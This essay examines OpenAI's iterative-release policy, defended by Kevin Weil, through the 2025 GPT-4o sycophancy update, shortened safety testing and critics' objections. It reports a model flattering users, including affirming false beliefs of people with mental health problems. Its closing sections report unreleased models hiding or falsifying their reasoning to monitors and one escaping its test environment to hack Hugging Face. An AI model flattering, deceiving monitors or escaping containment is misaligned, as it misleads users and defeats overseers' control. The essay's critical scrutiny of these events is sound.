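The update passed OpenAI's usual evals, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of people given the new version with those of people using the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were concerned mainly about its tone and style, and nobody had formally identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no eval for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to support their impression. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable test results and later called this the wrong decision.

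In its longer account, OpenAI traced the fault partly to training, in which a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings rewarded flattery because people often prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change in the update looked useful by itself, but together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

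The A/B test had the same weakness, because users like flattery and so it looks like an improvement in a test of what they like. This is a serious problem for Weil's argument and for the case for staged rollouts, since both depend on a company recognising a fault once enough people have encountered it. Here a small group of users encountered the fault before the full launch, and OpenAI took their reaction as a reason to go ahead.

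Weil discussed the episode on TBPN on 16 May. According to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil on Codex, GPT-5, sycophancy postmortem* (2025), he distinguished superficial flattery, or "glazing", from a more serious fault: the model had told people with real mental health problems that they were right about things that were not true. He said that several small factors had combined to cause the problem. OpenAI had since built evals to measure sycophancy. He also connected the problem with his plans for personalisation, since a model meant to be warm and supportive can slide into telling people what they want to hear.

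Weil's explanation matches OpenAI's account of how the model came to flatter people, but it does not explain the decision to release the model. Several small factors caused the flattery, and people at the company chose to launch despite a warning.

OpenAI changed its procedure as well as its tests. It said it would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates first, and announce even small changes to the model. These measures make it harder to release an update quickly because its test results are good. They are consistent with Weil's view that a company learns from release, since OpenAI adopted them because of what it had learned, though the most important lesson was to listen to its existing employees.

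#### The quick fix to GPT-5

In August 2025 users complained of the opposite problem, GPT-5's "wooden" personality, and OpenAI shipped a warmer version within two weeks of the launch. It made the change despite usage data that Weil described to Diamandis as "a really good story". He also said the launch had brought one of the largest waves of upgrades to the Plus subscription.

In August OpenAI acted on complaints despite good numbers, whereas in April it had trusted good numbers over its testers' doubts. It may have learned from the earlier mistake, but the August problem was also far easier to deal with. Users lost little while they waited, and their complaints pushed OpenAI towards more warmth, the quality that had gone too far in April. A company that relies on complaints will hear from people who find a model cold much sooner than from people it flatters.

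### What waiting and withdrawing can achieve

A delay by itself is weak evidence of caution. OpenAI gave safety as one of several reasons for postponing both the voice mode and Sora, but in each case it also had to improve the product and find enough computing power. A company that cared only about quality might have kept to much the same schedule. The restrictions at launch are better evidence. OpenAI prevented most Sora users from uploading a stranger's face because of the harm people might do with the feature, even though many of its artists wanted it and the restriction gained OpenAI nothing in quality or capacity.

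Rollbacks have a similar limit. Restoring the old GPT-4o removed the update's extra flattery from new conversations. But the rollback on April 29 could not undo any decision someone had already made that month to stop taking medicine or break with their family because ChatGPT approved of the idea. Closing Sora could not recall videos already downloaded and shared, or restore people's trust in real footage. *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, a commentary on the 2025 app, reports that its writer had stopped presuming that a video on Twitter was real.

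Early release is therefore easiest to defend when users can see a fault and fixing it ends its effects. When the harm would last, a developer has to rely on restrictions and testing before launch, as OpenAI did in 2024 with fake videos of real people. OpenAI handled the April update as an ordinary personality change, although its effects on some users could last just as long.

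## The critics' case and where they part from Weil

Most critics of OpenAI's release policy addressed the company, not Weil. Some of their best-known complaints are about events before he arrived, and others are about safety testing, which he did not run. These complaints still bear on his argument, because he defended the policy in public and assumed that OpenAI worked hard to find faults before each launch.

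### Complaints about OpenAI's safety work

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of AI more capable than all of humanity. He resigned in May 2024, less than a month before OpenAI announced Weil's appointment. In posts on X, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities (Fortune, 2024). According to The Decoder, he wanted OpenAI to use more of its resources to prepare for the next generations of models.

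About six people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had never given it the promised 20 percent of computing power, as Nolan (2025) recalled in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. If they were right, this charge is more serious than the line about shiny products, because a company can test every product properly and still neglect research on later models. Weil's case for early release is mostly about the product being released, so it doesn't address Leike's criticism.

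Later that May, OpenAI published a list of ten safety practices, starting with red teaming and testing before release. In July the Washington Post described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before its release, in a report that the Sun Journal republished. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and testers squeezed the Preparedness Framework's evaluations into a single week. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said "We basically failed at the process" and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

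A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff, and promised more time in future. A member of the preparedness team said that a week had been enough but that nobody wanted to repeat it. He also said he had agreed a fallback plan in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests had turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

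The fallback plan is the best part of this defence because it meant a bad result could have changed which model the public received, even if not the release date. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered.

On 11 April 2025, the day after Lenny's Podcast released its interview with Weil, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing further. Staff and outside groups now had days to do work that once took months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One tester called the change "reckless" and said OpenAI should be growing more cautious. GPT-4 had received six months of testing, according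 to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change. Greg Brockman confirmed the six-month wait in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026). But in those months OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model, partly to build up the computer systems GPT-4 would need.

Critics also objected to what OpenAI tested. It ran some tests on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, and a former technical employee called this bad practice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company did not seem to be keeping a commitment to test customised versions of its models. Someone who wants help with a weapon might train a model further on specialist material, so tests of the ordinary version can underestimate the danger. According to The Decoder,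 OpenAI had reported one result from a customised version of GPT-4o, on a biological task, but none for newer models. Adler had also called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble when he announced his departure in January 2025.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Heidecke was later one of several safety leaders to leave the company, according to Gizmodo.

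Automation is a fair answer to the complaint about time, since a computer can finish in hours what would take people weeks. It helps much less with dangers that nobody has written a test for. The claim about checkpoints is also riskier than it sounds, since a handful of small changes made GPT-4o sycophantic two weeks after the Financial Times report.

Altman had answered the general charge at DevDay in October 2024, when Weil read him an audience question about whether OpenAI was paying only "lip service" to alignment. He said that the problems OpenAI had expected when it started were nothing like the ones it later had to solve, and that at the time of GPT-3 he would have named the wrong techniques for making later models safe. The company therefore preferred to work out where abilities were heading and make the resulting system safe, instead of writing principles for a superintelligence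 in advance. He called o1 "our most aligned model ever", according to the transcript in *Building AGI in Real Time*. He added that the "sci-fi" ways AI could go wrong were important too, and that OpenAI had people thinking about them, though it was less clear what to do.

This is a good argument against detailed plans for distant systems. But Leike's complaint was about how much effort OpenAI put into the problem, and Altman gave no figure for that.

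### Finding faults at users' expense

Weil expected hundreds of millions of users to find faults that testers had missed. His critics object mainly to the risk to the public. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could do it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, thought OpenAI was making excuses for not isolating and checking its systems properly first.

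Part of the objection is about consent. Volunteers in a drug trial know they are taking part, and doctors watch them for side effects. Most people who open ChatGPT don't think of themselves as testers, and a person deceived by someone else's fake video never agreed to anything.

OpenAI's best reply is that waiting does harm too. At DevDay, Altman was also asked whether safety measures could keep useful tools from people who would benefit from them. "The honest answer is yes, that will happen sometimes," he said. Brockman told Thompson that about 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. If the answers are good, a delay deprives many people of help, but a dangerous mistake would reach just as many.

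A staged rollout reduces the harm, and asking for volunteers also addresses consent. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to ask for volunteers for some updates. Nolan pointed out that OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety did not mention staged deployment, although the company had used it for voice mode and Sora.

The critics are most convincing about faults that OpenAI could have found by itself. It had no eval for sycophancy in April 2025, and it could have written one without feedback from 500 million users. Weil is more convincing about effects that appear only after months of ordinary use, such as attachment to a friendly voice, because a laboratory would struggle to reproduce these however long it delayed a release.

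### Who decides that a model is ready

Weil wanted OpenAI to release its technology as soon as the company felt it was ready. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, was worried about how much evidence it would take to persuade OpenAI that a model wasn't ready. In March 2025 he praised most of OpenAI's statement on safety but objected to its passage on GPT-2. He thought the passage treated concerns as alarmist and implied that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and should otherwise "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

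OpenAI addressed Brundage's concern in the same statement, writing that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, even if it is not yet causing harm and the model is far from release. But seven weeks after his criticism, the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, which is very close to what he had feared.

Outsiders cannot easily check how a company applies its own rules. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, told the Washington Post that there were "no meaningful assurances" that companies followed their internal policies. OpenAI's board can overrule a launch decision, but it is also part of the company.

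Competition gives the company a reason to lower its standard. Weil said that rivals' progress was a motivation to go faster, and in April 2025 OpenAI wrote a clause about rivals into the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards that it requires of itself. It must first meet these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival's release has changed the risk.
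- It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This is partly reasonable, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will protect few people. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result and judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. The last condition is also easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lead the rest to lower their safeguards nearly to its own level, each adding a risk that seemed too small to matter.

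In the same revision, OpenAI narrowed the framework's scope by no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

Altman's best evidence that OpenAI would give up speed for safety was o1, which the company could have launched sooner. He told the DevDay audience that he was "very proud" OpenAI had not done so. He did not say how long the safety work had taken or what would have gone wrong without it, so nobody outside the company can check the example. It confirms that safety work takes time, which is why critics expect companies racing each other to do less and less of it.

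### Whether lessons carry over to stronger models

Weil agreed with OpenAI that AI progress is gradual. At DevDay he said he and his colleagues no longer quite saw AGI as something that would arrive overnight, as people used to imagine. Altman also expected progress to follow a smooth curve. He said an AI better at AI research than all of OpenAI would feel like "some sort of important discontinuity", but then decided that even this was probably part of the curve.

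Brundage did not object to iterative deployment. He had taken part in the decisions about GPT-2 and said its release was "100% consistent" with the later policy, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also said that none of that caution depended on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. OpenAI, however, used GPT-2 to illustrate a kind of caution that it had outgrown. If Brundage is right, OpenAI could be much more careful and still learn from gradual release, as it did in 2019.

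Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would always be so similar.

Zvi Mowshowitz made a more detailed objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He supported iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, with proper precautions. But he argued that steady improvement can still lead to what he called phase changes, where precautions that worked for one model fail for the next. He thought that GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 might all have been such changes, and that the most important ones were still to come. Greater ability could stop safety methods from working just as it made failures far more dangerous. For example, a developer could check a model by reading its reasoning only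 until the model could disguise it.

Weil says that today's AI model is the worst you will ever use. If abilities keep growing, it may also be the least dangerous, and years of harmless mistakes would be weak evidence about the mistakes of its successors. Weil could reply that this is a reason to learn as much as possible while the models are weak. Mowshowitz accepts that, but only if a company uses what it learns partly "to figure out when to stop". The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework come closest to a rule for when to stop, but they cover only a few severe risks.

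Brockman told Thompson that during 2026 OpenAI had painstakingly written instructions showing its models the right way to do things at the company. He said some of these made GPT-6 Astra perform worse, because it could find better methods by itself. The example supports Weil's advice against building too much around a model's present weaknesses. It also supports Trager and Mowshowitz, since guidance that had helped one model hindered the next within a year, although these instructions were not safeguards.

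### Whether mistakes can be reversed

Weil was relaxed about failed launches because OpenAI could roll them back. Mowshowitz agreed that the ability to switch a model off makes iterative deployment reasonable. He pointed out that critics in 2019 had wanted OpenAI to publish all of GPT-2 at once, when nobody knew what people would do with it. Fears about how people would use it turned out to be unfounded, but releasing the model in steps let OpenAI find that out while it could still stop.

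The method therefore depends on the developer keeping control of the model. OpenAI can withdraw a version of ChatGPT from its own computers, but once it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model works), anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away. OpenAI says developers should consider this kind of tampering before sharing weights.

Mowshowitz also thought that OpenAI ignored the indirect effects of a launch. In his view, the main effects of ChatGPT's release were to set off a rush of interest and spending on AI, bring OpenAI money and attention, and help turn it into a product company. A rollback would not have undone any of that. He added that releasing every model the moment it is ready encourages other companies to do the same.

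Altman had accepted at DevDay that the consequences of skipping safety work might be unacceptable by the time of a model like o3. OpenAI released o3 five days after the Financial Times report on shorter testing. Shorter tests are not necessarily worse, but by Altman's reasoning OpenAI should have been doing more testing at that point.

Brockman replied in 2026 that a company cannot undo a delay either. He expected attackers to get strong hacking abilities eventually, and he argued that defenders had a limited time to use them first to find and fix weaknesses. When developers restricted access too tightly, defenders lost part of that time. This is a good argument for giving a model to security teams early, but not for giving it to everyone, because the defenders' advantage lasts only as long as attackers have to wait.

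### Stronger models kept inside the company

Weil had left OpenAI by the time this disagreement became most serious. In August 2025 he had told Diamandis that OpenAI released new abilities once they were ready rather than rationing them. Mills (2026) gave a very different account in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on 24 November 2026.

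More than two dozen sources told Mills that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning, or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

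This does not prove Weil wrong about August 2025, since he had made safety a condition of release. But if the employees are right, that condition now rules out the strongest models, and the rest of his argument doesn't apply to them, because users can't find faults in a model they can't use. A long period of internal use would also make Trager's problem worse, since the next model released to the public would differ much more from the last.

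"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", Anthropic told Mills. Earlier in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman afterwards slowed parts of OpenAI's frontier research and delayed a major training run, according to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. In September he talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Two months later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. They would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

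Brockman still defended wide access in September 2026. He told Thompson it was very important that a few laboratories not keep these abilities to themselves forever. But he also said that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development", and that OpenAI would raise its standards for them as its models became more capable.

Thompson asked why OpenAI had not used its models earlier to look for holes in its own security, although it had been warning about AI hacking since February. Brockman said that a couple of months earlier might also have been a good time, but that weaker models would have made much less progress. Thompson then asked how a company avoids putting off work because a future AI will be able to do it, which is the risk in applying Weil's model maximalism to safety. Brockman answered that early in the year OpenAI had assigned some of its best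 engineers to build a more secure test environment. In his experience, it always takes "a little bit longer than you expect" for AI to take over a job, so a company still has to build its own controls.
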